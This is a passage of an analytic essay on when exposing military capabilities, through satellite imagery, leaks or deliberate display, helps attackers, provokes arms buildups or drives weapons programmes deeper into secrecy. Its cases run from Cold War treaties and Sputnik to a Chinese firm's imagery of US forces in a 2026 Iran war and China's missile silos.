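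The Cold War arms talks are the closest thing to an experiment, because the same two countries failed to agree and later succeeded. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The similar SALT I talks succeeded several years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. In the early 1980s, talks on banning intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Satellites could not keep track of these missiles, because they travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. But the Soviet Union did not want inspectors in its missile factories, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either.

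When the talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators found a way to reveal less. The United States proposed monitoring a single production site with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

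Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes largely from what officials wrote about the dangers of inspection, and the Soviet generals' motives suggest that officials may exaggerate those dangers to avoid embarrassment. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of those races.

### Publication without a deal

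In the model, a state that opens itself to inspection receives a better share of whatever is in dispute. If an outsider exposes it instead, the state receives nothing in return, and its rival, which has made no promises, may learn enough to attack it more effectively.

A deal can also limit what inspectors see. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman think easy access to those bases could have given the United States targeting information for a later war. Such agreements don't bind independent analysts who use satellite images.

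Inspectors normally report to a few governments, whereas anyone can read a post on social media. The British ministers who feared that France would learn about their empty stores could keep inspectors away. Today, an analyst's post meant for voters in one country may also inform a militia on another continent.

Publication can also improve the prospects for a deal. In the worked example, agreement failed because the monitoring state could detect only 20% of attempts. Public images that raised this to 31% would make a deal possible without inspectors, but only if they revealed little else, as with a count of silos whose locations the rival already knows. Coe and Vaynman also assume that the monitoring state never wrongly detects arming. Outside analysts do misread images, and false alarms make a deal harder to keep because a state that honours it may be punished anyway.

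### MizarVision and the Iran war

In February 2026 a small Chinese company called MizarVision began posting satellite pictures of American forces gathering around Iran. Its software finds military equipment in the pictures and labels it by type. The company owns no satellites and uses images from the European Space Agency and six private Chinese operators, according to *Kiinalaiset satelliittikuvat näyttävät USA:n asevoimien ryhmitystä lähes reaaliajassa*, an article in the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset. The Chinese state owns 5.5% of MizarVision, which a China specialist told Australia's ABC News is a small share by Chinese standards.

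MizarVision published its first large batch of images on 20 February, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. On 24 February it published the locations of Patriot air-defence systems at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Two days later it posted pictures of both American aircraft carriers in the region and of the runway at Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. On 27 February it showed dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan and F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda in Israel. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, in what Washington called Operation Epic Fury. By 1 March the company had also published images of bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

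Iran hit Prince Sultan less than 48 hours after the 27 February post and wounded an American service member, who later died. In April, *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), published by ABC News, reported that the Pentagon believed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) was using the company's images to help choose targets. A source in the Defense Intelligence Agency, the American military's intelligence arm, said that the IRGC was monitoring the posts and that specific equipment identified in them had then come under attack. A second American official confirmed that the classified assessment existed.

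MizarVision did not answer ABC's questions. China's foreign ministry said that it understood the pictures came from open sources and that releasing them was routine market practice. Michael Dahm, a former US intelligence officer now at George Washington University, had not seen the American assessment, but he found it suspicious that a business had been giving away its product for so long.

On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision, two other Chinese satellite companies and an Iranian arms exporter. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from that day describes the three satellite companies differently. The department's second *Fact Sheet* (2026), from 24 August, adds an Iranian firm, Dadenegar.

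| Company | What it did, according to the State Department |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Published open-source images detailing US military activity |
| The Earth Eye | Provided satellite images to Iran |
| Chang Guang Satellite Technology | Collected images of US and allied sites to support Iranian requests |
| Dadenegar | Helped Iran's military with targeting, using commercial Chinese images for some of the work |

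The State Department sanctioned MizarVision under a rule about assisting Iran with arms, but the only conduct it described was publication. The department's statement about Dadenegar is the closest it has come to saying publicly that Iran used commercial pictures to select targets, and that statement does not name the supplier. The claim that Iran specifically used MizarVision's posts therefore rests on a classified assessment, which anonymous officials described to reporters.

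The timing of the attacks adds little support. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* notes that Iran later struck several of the places MizarVision had shown, and the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026), makes a similar point. But MizarVision had shown bases in most of the countries that host American forces in the region, and Iran hit many of them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), CNN counted 16 damaged American installations, and NBC News cited research that found 100 targets struck at 11 bases. So many bases were photographed, and so many attacked, that the two lists would overlap even if nobody in Iran had seen the posts.

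A hit on one particular aircraft is better evidence that Iran had good pictures. In comments carried by HeadTopics' *Chinese Satellite Imagery Aids Iran in Targeting US and Allied Forces*, the retired Australian general Gus McLachlan pointed to the precision of an attack on an American E-3 radar plane. MizarVision had shown seven E-3s at Prince Sultan before the war. But Iran had several possible suppliers, and we cannot tell from the precision of a strike who supplied the picture.

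Johnson, Andringa and colleagues (2026), in *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases*, reported for the Financial Times that the IRGC had bought a satellite from a Chinese company and may have used it to prepare a strike on Prince Sultan Air Base on 14 March. *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Russia had surveyed 11 countries by satellite and shared the results with Iran. Ukraine has reason to publicise such a claim because it is at war with Russia, but if the claim is even partly true, Iran depended less on what it could find on social media.

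It is also unclear how much satellite pictures helped Iran in a later attack. On 17 July Iranian missiles hit sleeping quarters at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had obtained detailed pictures of the base from Chinese sources beforehand. The officials cited in the report would not name the firms involved. A White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets, though the White House had an interest in playing down Iran's success. Analysts who spoke to the Journal thought the pictures were probably one of several sources of information.

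MizarVision's posts before 28 February showed forces that were about to attack Iran, so the posts could have warned Iran of the first strike as well as helping it retaliate. The publicity did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking, just as pictures of Russian troops around Ukraine did not stop Russia from invading in 2022. People who welcomed the pictures of Russian troops and condemned MizarVision's may have good reasons, but those reasons must come from their view of the two wars, because both sets of pictures gave the same kind of information.

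### What Iran could already see

Defenders of open publication can reply that a serious military already knows where its enemy's bases are. Runways, missile silos and data centres stay in place for decades, so a country with its own reconnaissance satellites learns little from a newspaper's picture of one. On this view, publication mainly helps attackers that have poor intelligence or are looking for forces that have recently moved.

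Iran's position in 2026 supports part of this reply. According to Verkkouutiset, Iran had about ten satellites but could not watch the region constantly and in detail. It certainly knew where Prince Sultan Air Base was, but it would have had more trouble learning which aircraft were there on a given day and where the Patriot batteries stood. MizarVision posted both details. They were useful only briefly, because aircraft can leave within hours and a Patriot battery can move too, so an attacker would need a missile ready to fire while the picture was still accurate.

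Weaker attackers have more to gain from published information. The State Department says that Chang Guang earlier gave satellite pictures to the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia in Yemen, to help them target American forces. The Houthis have no satellites, so if the accusation is true, they received pictures they could not have taken themselves. This would have been a private arrangement, but free posts could give a similar group some of the same help without it having to find a willing supplier or pay for the pictures.

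The reply is less convincing about the inside of a fixed base. The missiles of 17 July hit the part of Muwaffaq Salti where soldiers slept. Iran did not need a satellite to know that the base existed, but an attacker who knows only a base's location would have to guess which buildings matter. Fuel, radar and sleeping quarters may stay in the same places for years, so labels that identify them may help even an attacker who already has a picture. The labels save skilled analysts time, and a military without such analysts may learn something new from them.

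Even a strong rival can miss a fixed site, as the United States did with some Soviet missile complexes until 1961. If a weapon works only while an enemy is unaware of it, merely revealing that it exists can do harm.

### Delay, blurring and missing coordinates

Publishers can try to keep a picture's value to the public while removing what an attacker would use. The simplest way is to delay its release, which works well for anything that moves. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a two-week-old picture of an aircraft carrier is almost no help in finding it. The same delay gives almost no protection to a fuel depot or a barracks, because they stay in the same place.

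During the Iran war, Planet Labs, an American company that sells satellite images, first delayed the release of its Middle East images by 14 days. In April it began withholding them indefinitely, after the US government asked all imagery providers to do so. International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that the restriction applied retroactively to images taken from 9 March. One reason a 14-day delay was not enough may be that older images still show where fixed targets are, but neither the company nor the government has given this explanation.

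Delaying the release of pictures of a damaged base also denies an attacker information about whether its missiles hit, which it would use to decide whether to fire again. The State Department says that Dadenegar helped Iran assess damage as well as choose targets. But delay also prevents citizens of the country under attack from checking what their government tells them. When journalists used satellite images to examine damage to American bases, a military spokesperson disputed experts' reading of the images but declined to give specifics before the conflict ended. A two-week delay may also make a picture that warns of an invasion useless.

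Blurring an image reduces its detail without delaying its release. A fighter jet about 19 metres long covers more than 60 pixels in an image where each pixel represents 30 centimetres, but only about six where each represents 3 metres. The coarser image may still show that a base has filled with aircraft, but it makes their type difficult to identify. That may be enough for a reader who wants to know whether a war is coming. Blurring gives less protection against an attacker who wants to hit the largest group of aircraft, whatever their type.

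Verkkouutiset reports that MizarVision apparently reduced the quality of its own pictures deliberately, to hide how much detail the satellites could capture. The pictures still had enough detail to label individual types of aircraft. Blurring a single building in a sharp picture also shows readers which building somebody wanted to hide, and they may find it in another company's images.

Leaving out coordinates protects very little on land. A reader who knows the name of an air base can find it on a public map, and even an unnamed base has runways that someone can match against other images. Leaving them out is more useful at sea, where there are no landmarks. Zwartz and Calderwood note that MizarVision posted a picture of an Iranian drone carrier on 2 February without stating the ship's location, though it traced the movements of American carriers in detail. The picture shows that the company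 could leave a location out, but one picture does not establish a policy.

Other public data can reveal a ship's position even when a published picture omits it. On 28 February MizarVision used flight-tracking software to follow an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to an area of the Arabian Sea where one of the carriers was operating, and suggested that the aircraft was protecting the carrier. Removing the coordinates from a picture of a ship may therefore do little to hide it if the ship's escorts are broadcasting their own positions.

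A more effective precaution is to publish a conclusion without the photograph behind it, just as the sensor in the missile treaty revealed only one fact about each missile. An analyst could report that the number of combat aircraft in a region had doubled without naming the bases. But readers would then have to trust the analyst, and a photograph is persuasive largely because they can examine it themselves. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could inspect a site and report only whether a state was complying with a deal, but both sides would need to believe that the inspector was honest and free of spies. An independent analyst could similarly show the full evidence to a few trusted reviewers and publish only the finding.

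All these precautions depend on other publishers taking them too. Vantor, another American satellite company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating and sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said that MizarVision was not a customer and that the pictures it had posted during the war did not come from Planet's satellites. The chairman of a congressional committee raised the possibility in a letter that some came from the European company Airbus, according to To Vima. Airbus did not respond to the Inquirer's request for comment. If MizarVision was using Western images, Western companies could cut off part of its supply, but they have no control over the Chinese operators.

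MizarVision used the American sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement, so the sanctions did not obviously embarrass the company. Iran still had images despite the limits on Western ones. Within days of the July attack in Jordan, it published pictures of the damage that were sharper than the commercial images available to the Wall Street Journal.

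## Does exposure provoke arms buildups, even when governments already knew?

Exposing a weapons or AI programme can make a rivalry more dangerous if it leads the other side to build more weapons, even when it doesn't help an attacker find targets. A government may arm because it learns something new about its rival. It may also have known the facts for months and arm only after publication, when voters, legislators and allies learn them and press it to act.

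Public exposure can appear to cause an arms buildup that a government had already planned. Suppose that in January a government's satellites find 200 new missile silos in a rival's desert, and it secretly decides to build 50 more missiles. In July a newspaper prints pictures of the silos, and in September the government announces the 50 missiles. The pictures changed nothing, but readers will naturally think they led to the missiles. If the government had announced 80 missiles instead, the pictures might account for the extra 30. Only someone who knows the January plan can tell these two cases apart, and governments rarely publish such plans.

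### Sputnik and the parade bombers

The Soviet Union exposed its progress in rocketry when it launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States built faster afterwards. In *The SSBN in National Security*, the American admiral Richard Mies writes that alarm over Sputnik and the apparent missile gap meant the Navy's submarine force had to speed up work on a submarine that could fire ballistic missiles. Many people had thought such missiles too large and dangerous to put in a submarine. The first such submarine, the USS *George Washington*, went to sea a little more than three years after Sputnik.

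Sputnik probably worked by both routes at once. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile that summer, so American officials already had reason to take its rockets seriously, but much of the public first took them seriously when the satellite passed overhead. The launch also came just as forecasts of Soviet missile numbers began to rise. Mies mentions the two alarms together, and we cannot say how much of the hurry each caused. The Navy already had a missile submarine programme before Sputnik, which it then accelerated.

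The new submarine added to the arms race, but it may have made a crisis less dangerous. Satellites can locate missile silos, but a submarine on patrol is hard to find, so its owner has less reason to fire early for fear of losing its missiles. A buildup after an exposure can therefore worsen arms-race stability while improving crisis stability, depending on what the frightened side builds.

A rival can also learn something false. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, describes the Soviet Aviation Day parade of 1955. The Soviet Air Force had only a few M-4 long-range bombers, and it flew them past in a way meant to make spectators believe it had many more. A year later, the US Air Force produced an exaggerated estimate of the Soviet bomber fleet, which Congress could not check against the U-2 photographs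 because they were secret. The parade gave Moscow a reputation for strength, but it probably also helped secure funding for a stronger American air force.

### Weapons that work only in secret

Unlike a bomber, some weapons stop working when the enemy learns about them. They usually depend on a weakness that the enemy could repair if it knew about it, such as a flaw in the software that controls its missiles. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, Green and Long (2020) call these weapons clandestine capabilities and ask when a state would choose to reveal one.

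If the owner of such a secret keeps quiet, the rival will underestimate the owner and may take risks it would otherwise avoid. If the owner announces without proof that it can switch off the rival's missiles, the rival may not believe it. If the owner proves the claim, the rival can find the flaw and fix it, and the owner loses both the weapon and any deterrent effect it had. Japan faced much the same problem in 1904, when explaining to Russia how it would win would have made victory less likely.

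Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. They were thinking mainly of crises and wars, when a state may need the secret within days. Green and Long argue that a long peacetime competition is different, because a government is then trying to influence its rival's plans, and its own allies, over many years. According to their article, a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace it with something similar and doubts that its rival would respond effectively.

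An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose a secret is worth 100 to its owner in a future war, and revealing it would bring a political gain worth 25. If the rival has a 90% chance of countering it and a substitute would restore only 10% of the lost value, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, so the owner should keep the secret. If the chance of a counter is 20% and a substitute would restore 70%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, so the owner should reveal it. The owner should also reveal it if the chance of a counter is 90% but a substitute would restore 90% of the value, because the expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.

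Two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate the extremes. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses the first. After Soviet air defence forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. This revealed to Soviet commanders that the Americans could hear them. But new procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the air defence forces were powerful enough inside the Soviet bureaucracy to resist an overhaul. The United States also had other ways of listening.

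The other decision concerned CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme that, according to East German intelligence sources, could interfere with the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear weapons. The United States said nothing about it. Green and Long think this was because Soviet engineers could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. The engineers may have done so for the nuclear forces in the mid-1980s anyway.

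Their best evidence that new information can cause a buildup is the Soviet response to a leaked secret. During the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the American capability to Moscow. The Soviet Union did make its submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them. The Soviet Navy acted because it had learned of the problem, without any press coverage or public pressure.

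American officials later spoke more openly about the mission, though not about its methods. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) examined their public statements and concluded that a reasonable reader would infer that the United States meant to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. But it acknowledged that Soviet leaders may have already assumed this, because they would have done the same if they had the necessary technology. In that case, Moscow learned little from the statements that it could respond to by building weapons.

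The Soviet submarines did change their behaviour. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly near the American coast. As the missiles improved, the submarines withdrew to waters near home, where aircraft, shore-based missiles and surface ships could protect them. They withdrew partly because the West was getting better at finding submarines. But longer-range missiles made the withdrawal possible, and Soviet commanders had long preferred defence, so what the Americans had revealed does not explain the whole change.

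*Conceal or Reveal?* argues that the submarine contest confirms its two conditions. The contest is a demanding test in one respect, because American decisions about secrecy changed while the two rivals stayed the same. But it is only one case, involving two countries with unusually large navies and intelligence services.

A government may be able to avoid the choice by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long give the example of stealth, which makes aircraft hard to detect on radar. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked, and apparently fed it false information about the details. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet planners could now better anticipate the threat, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat stealth. Holmes recommends the same approach for weapons such as long-range anti-ship missiles. A government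 would show its rival that it can hit a ship at a certain distance, but keep the technical data secret.

This protects the weapon from countermeasures, but a rival may respond by building a copy. It needs much less information for that, since knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough to justify paying engineers to try. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange in the same journal to which Green and Long contributed, discusses the risk that technology will spread from clandestine capabilities. The risk matters here because the two conditions compare the owner's political gain with its loss of military advantage. A copy harms the owner even when its own weapon still works perfectly, and it may harm third countries more. The Soviet Tu-160 bomber is an example of a rival answering an exposed weapon with one of its own. Mahnken says the American B-1 influenced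 its development.

### Making a rival spend badly

Mahnken thinks a state may reveal a weapon in order to provoke a buildup, whereas most people who worry about such provocation assume it is a mistake. He argues that hiding a weapon delays a rival's response, while revealing one can bring the response forward and perhaps influence what form it takes. If the rival spends its money on something useless, or on defending its own territory, it has less for weapons that threaten the first state.

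In his clearest example, the United States worked on several very fast, high-flying aircraft in the late 1950s and 1960s, including the XB-70 bomber, but most never entered service. The Soviet Union responded with two expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile. By the time it had them, the United States was planning to send its bombers in low, under the radar, and neither weapon was well suited to stopping them.

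The Soviet Union was especially susceptible to this strategy. From 1945 until the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, and air defence still took about 15% of its military budget after intercontinental missiles arrived. American strategists therefore had good reason to expect that the B-1 bomber, which the United States developed openly, would keep the Soviet Union spending on air defence. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed in 1987 that the American ability to enter Soviet airspace had already forced the Soviet Union to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in strategic air defence.

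It is hard to tell how much of this spending American disclosures caused, because a state that has always spent heavily on air defence would probably have continued anyway. Mahnken reports that the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8% a year after the United States deployed the F-117, its first stealth attack aircraft. But the F-117 became operational in 1983 and the Pentagon did not unveil it until 1988, so the Soviet Union may have been reacting to press reports about stealth, which began in 1975, to what its spies had found, or to the B-1. The XB-70 case shows that a rival can waste money responding to an exposed programme, but it doesn't show whether a government can cause this deliberately, because the United States did not design the XB-70 as a trap.

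American officials tried to arrange it once. In 1983 and 1984 they ran four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy a missile warhead in flight. They planned to deceive observers by blowing up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. In the first three tests, the interceptor missed by too much for the plan to be used. For the fourth, they removed the explosive but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and they announced a success.

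The deception began as a way to hide the real state of American missile defence and later became an attempt to make Moscow spend. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, recalled a belief that "the great technical potential of the United States had scored again", but he was describing their reaction to President Reagan's announcement of his missile defence plans, so his recollection is little evidence of the rigged test's effect. The Pentagon dropped the deception partly because discovery would have damaged its reputation for technical superiority. A 1993 New York Times article that Mahnken cites reported that the deception had also fooled Congress, which funded the American programme.

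Mahnken lists five factors to consider when deciding what to reveal: how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how fast it can produce a counter, how much effort that will take, and how quickly the revealing state can make its next move. Green and Long consider several of the same factors, but they hope that a slow, reluctant rival will not counter the revealed capability, whereas Mahnken often hopes for an expensive reaction. A disclosure that fails by his standard because the rival does nothing might therefore count as a success by theirs.

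Politicians also disclose weapons to influence voters at home, so not every disclosure is a move in the contest with Moscow. The defence secretary Harold Brown announced the existence of stealth technology in August 1980, during a presidential campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1. The announcement shocked the programme's managers. The Reagan administration, having accused Carter of playing politics, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117.

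Some of Mahnken's suggestions could also bring an economic advantage but greatly reduce safety. He proposes, for instance, that the United States might show that it can threaten a rival's nuclear forces and command systems. The rival would then spend more on protecting its nuclear weapons and have less for conventional forces. It might also build many more nuclear weapons, so that some would survive an attack, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of one. A government might accept those risks to win a long competition, but it should be much more reluctant if its aim is to avoid nuclear war.

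Mahnken expects disclosures to work better in peacetime, since a new weapon revealed in a crisis is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, see more use for revelation during a crisis. They argue that a state may reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Such a state has a strong motive to reveal something, but its rival will have very little time to check whether it is true.

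### Telling Moscow that its bluff had failed

A state can also reveal what it knows about its rival's weakness. Mahnken treats this as a problem parallel to revealing a weapon. His example is President Kennedy, who let Khrushchev know that the United States knew it was ahead in ballistic missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, delivered the message publicly in a speech on 21 October 1961. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

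Khrushchev already knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Gilpatric's speech showed him that the Americans knew too, and that they were prepared to say so in front of their allies and his. For four years he had drawn influence from missiles he did not have. After the speech he could accept the loss of that influence, build the missiles, or look for a quicker way to regain it.

Nine days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech did not prompt it.

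The more serious charge is that the speech helped to bring about the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Historians who stress the nuclear balance see this as a quick way to correct it. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could cross an ocean but hundreds of shorter-range ones, which could reach American cities from Cuba. By this account, Khrushchev needed to correct the balance quickly because his bluff had failed.

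Other historians emphasize the defence of Cuba. The United States had sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and the Cuban and Soviet governments expected another attempt. Khrushchev later maintained that he had sent the missiles to protect the island, though he added in his memoirs that they would also have evened the balance of power. Still other historians think he wanted more leverage in the dispute over Berlin. These motives are compatible, and Khrushchev might have found the deployment more attractive because he thought it would serve all of them.

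The choice of weapon partly supports the first group. Soviet troops in Cuba might have deterred an invasion with much less risk, so missiles aimed at American cities made most sense if Khrushchev also wanted to change the nuclear balance. But even if the balance was his main concern, the speech may not have prompted his decision. The United States was ahead and adding missiles whether or not Gilpatric said so, and Khrushchev made his decision in the spring of 1962, more than half a year after the speech. At most, we can reasonably claim that the speech made it impossible for him to keep bluffing.

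It is even harder to blame the speech for the long Soviet buildup that followed. American intelligence agencies had expected the buildup before Gilpatric spoke, because they thought Moscow was waiting for a better missile. Exposure may have made the new missile seem more urgent, but the Soviet Union had begun work on it while the world still believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles.

### China's missile silos

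Testing the second route, in which publication creates pressure over facts that officials already know, requires a case where outsiders published something a government had probably already seen. China's missile silos come close to such a case. In June 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California, identified about 120 suspected missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the north-western province of Gansu. The next month the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks nuclear arsenals, found more than 100 at a second site, also in western China. Within days, other analysts outside government spotted underground construction at a place where China has tested nuclear weapons.

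The images of the silos came from Planet, a commercial company whose fleet of more than 200 satellites could by then photograph all of the Earth's land every day, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, the political scientists who wrote the article, study how such images affect government secrecy. They think US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, had probably known about the sites for a long time, since the government has much better satellites than any company.

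Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter, and said the public was now learning what it had been saying all along. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg suggest two reasons why it had not published the sites itself. It may have wanted to protect its sources, which it no longer endangered by confirming sites that were already public. The government may also have wanted to avoid domestic pressure for a more confrontational policy towards China. The second explanation is a guess, but if it is right, American officials themselves believed that exposure could create such pressure and kept quiet for that reason.

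The tweet is hard to reconcile with a government that feared public pressure. Strategic Command was arguing for new nuclear weapons at the time, and independent researchers had just published supporting evidence that it could not easily have released itself. When a discovery surprises the public and helps an official programme, one part of the government may be using it to press the rest, even if the pressure seems to come from outside.

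Much of the American nuclear modernisation was under way before anybody outside government had seen a silo near Yumen. The B-21 bomber, for example, was already in development when Green and Long wrote about its secrecy in 2017, and the United States had also decided to replace its land-based missiles and missile submarines. Pictures of the silos cannot have started these programmes, although advocates could use the pictures to defend them.

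The argument about whether those programmes were enough came later. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress to review American nuclear strategy concluded that the existing plans were necessary but not sufficient, because the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength, Russia and China. China's growing arsenal was central to that conclusion, but the commissioners had access to classified information and would have known about the silos even without press reports.

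Publication may have had more effect on people without such access. Before 2021, a member of Congress who doubted official warnings about China could ask for proof that the Pentagon would not release. Afterwards, anybody could look at the rows of construction sites in the desert. That must have made it harder to argue for a smaller force, and may have made it easier to win votes for money the Pentagon already wanted. Such an effect would be real but hard to see in a count of missiles, because it would consist of programmes surviving budget fights or avoiding cuts.

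The case has become harder to interpret since the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. If the United States now deploys more warheads, its reasons will include the end of that limit and the size of Russia's arsenal as well as China's silos. Insofar as the silos are a reason, it will be mostly because China built them. The effect of publishing the pictures is only the difference between what Washington does now and what it would have done with the same knowledge in secret.

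China may not have minded being found. According to Mahnken, Beijing used to hide new weapons to avoid provoking a response, but more recently it has preferred to display them. It paraded two new missiles in 2015, including one that the press calls the "Guam killer", and several more in 2019. Its missile ranges contain realistic mock-ups of American bases in Japan, visible to commercial satellites. Mahnken counts these as deliberate displays, though the mock-ups are also useful for target practice.

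Some analysts therefore think Beijing expected people to see the silos too. The nuclear expert James Acton has described them as a possible shell game, in which China builds more silos than it has missiles and moves the missiles among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker wants to aim two warheads at every silo that might hold a missile. The attacker would need 40 warheads if 20 missiles sat in 20 silos, but ten times as many if the same 20 missiles were hidden among 200 silos.

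A shell game, in which a few missiles are hidden among many silos, works only if the other side can see the silos but not which ones are full. Satellite photographs provide almost exactly this combination. They also invite worst-case planning, because a cautious American official who counts 200 silos may prepare for 200 missiles. If China was playing such a game, the independent analysts who found the silos helped Beijing slightly, and perhaps the Pentagon too. The United States would probably have felt the same need for more warheads without them, since its own satellites could also count the silos. China has never said publicly how many missiles it intends to put in the silos, so it could be playing a shell game or building a very large arsenal.

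### From photographs to public pressure

Kennedy had several days to think about the Cuban missiles before the public heard of them, even in the middle of an election campaign, because his government had taken the photographs and could decide when to release them. Today a company might have photographed the launchers too, and the president could not control when the public saw those pictures. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg argue that this loss of control can push leaders towards confrontation if the pictures stir up public opinion.

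*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) tested the first half of that argument with survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different information and compare their answers. Because chance decides who sees what, a difference between the groups is likely to come from the information and not from people's politics. Commercial satellite images changed opinions and, depending on what they contained, could strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from the government.

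The finding makes the second route believable, but several more things would have to happen before a government built a new missile. People in an experiment read what researchers give them, whereas most voters never looked at a silo in Gansu. An opinion formed in a few minutes may not last until the next election, and even a lasting one may matter less to the voter than taxes or jobs. Officials also decide the size of a nuclear force over decades, using secret information and advice from the armed services and weapons manufacturers. Public opinion can influence those decisions but can't determine them.

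Legislators are probably a more important audience than the public. They vote on weapons budgets, many of them lack access to the most sensitive intelligence, and they can use a photograph to support their case in committee. We can't infer from an experiment on the public how a senator with a missile base in her state will respond to the same picture, since she may have wanted the missiles before she saw it.

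The experiments also give no reason to expect that publication will always favour a buildup. If commercial images can weaken a government's claims, they can also weaken exaggerated claims about an enemy. If a private company had taken the pictures of Soviet airfields that Eisenhower could not publish in 1956 and sold them to a newspaper, the people calling for more American bombers would have found it much harder to defend exaggerated claims about the number of Soviet bombers.

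## Does exposure stop hidden weapons programmes or drive them deeper into secrecy?

In 1956 Eisenhower had good evidence that the Soviet bomber force was small, but he couldn't publish it without admitting to the U-2 flights. A government that discovers a forbidden weapons programme abroad often faces the same difficulty. If it publishes its evidence, other governments may help to stop the programme, but those running it may also work out how they were discovered and hide their work better next time. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma.

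In their draft book *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson compare what a government gains by exposing a cheat with what it loses when others adapt. People who learn that their calls were intercepted will change how they communicate. A human source may go to prison or be killed. The owner of a site shown in a satellite photograph can cover or move it. The government faces no dilemma if the owner can't afford to adapt, or would have learned anyway that the site had been found.

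The United States gained a great deal by publishing its pictures of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but the CIA warned in a March 1963 memo that, as a result, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials found clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries punish Pakistan, but they kept quiet.

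Carnegie and Carson think a government usually can't escape the dilemma by publishing only its conclusion, because others know it has a stake in the matter. Showing the full evidence only to close allies doesn't solve the problem either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it may also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

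### When publicity spreads the cheating

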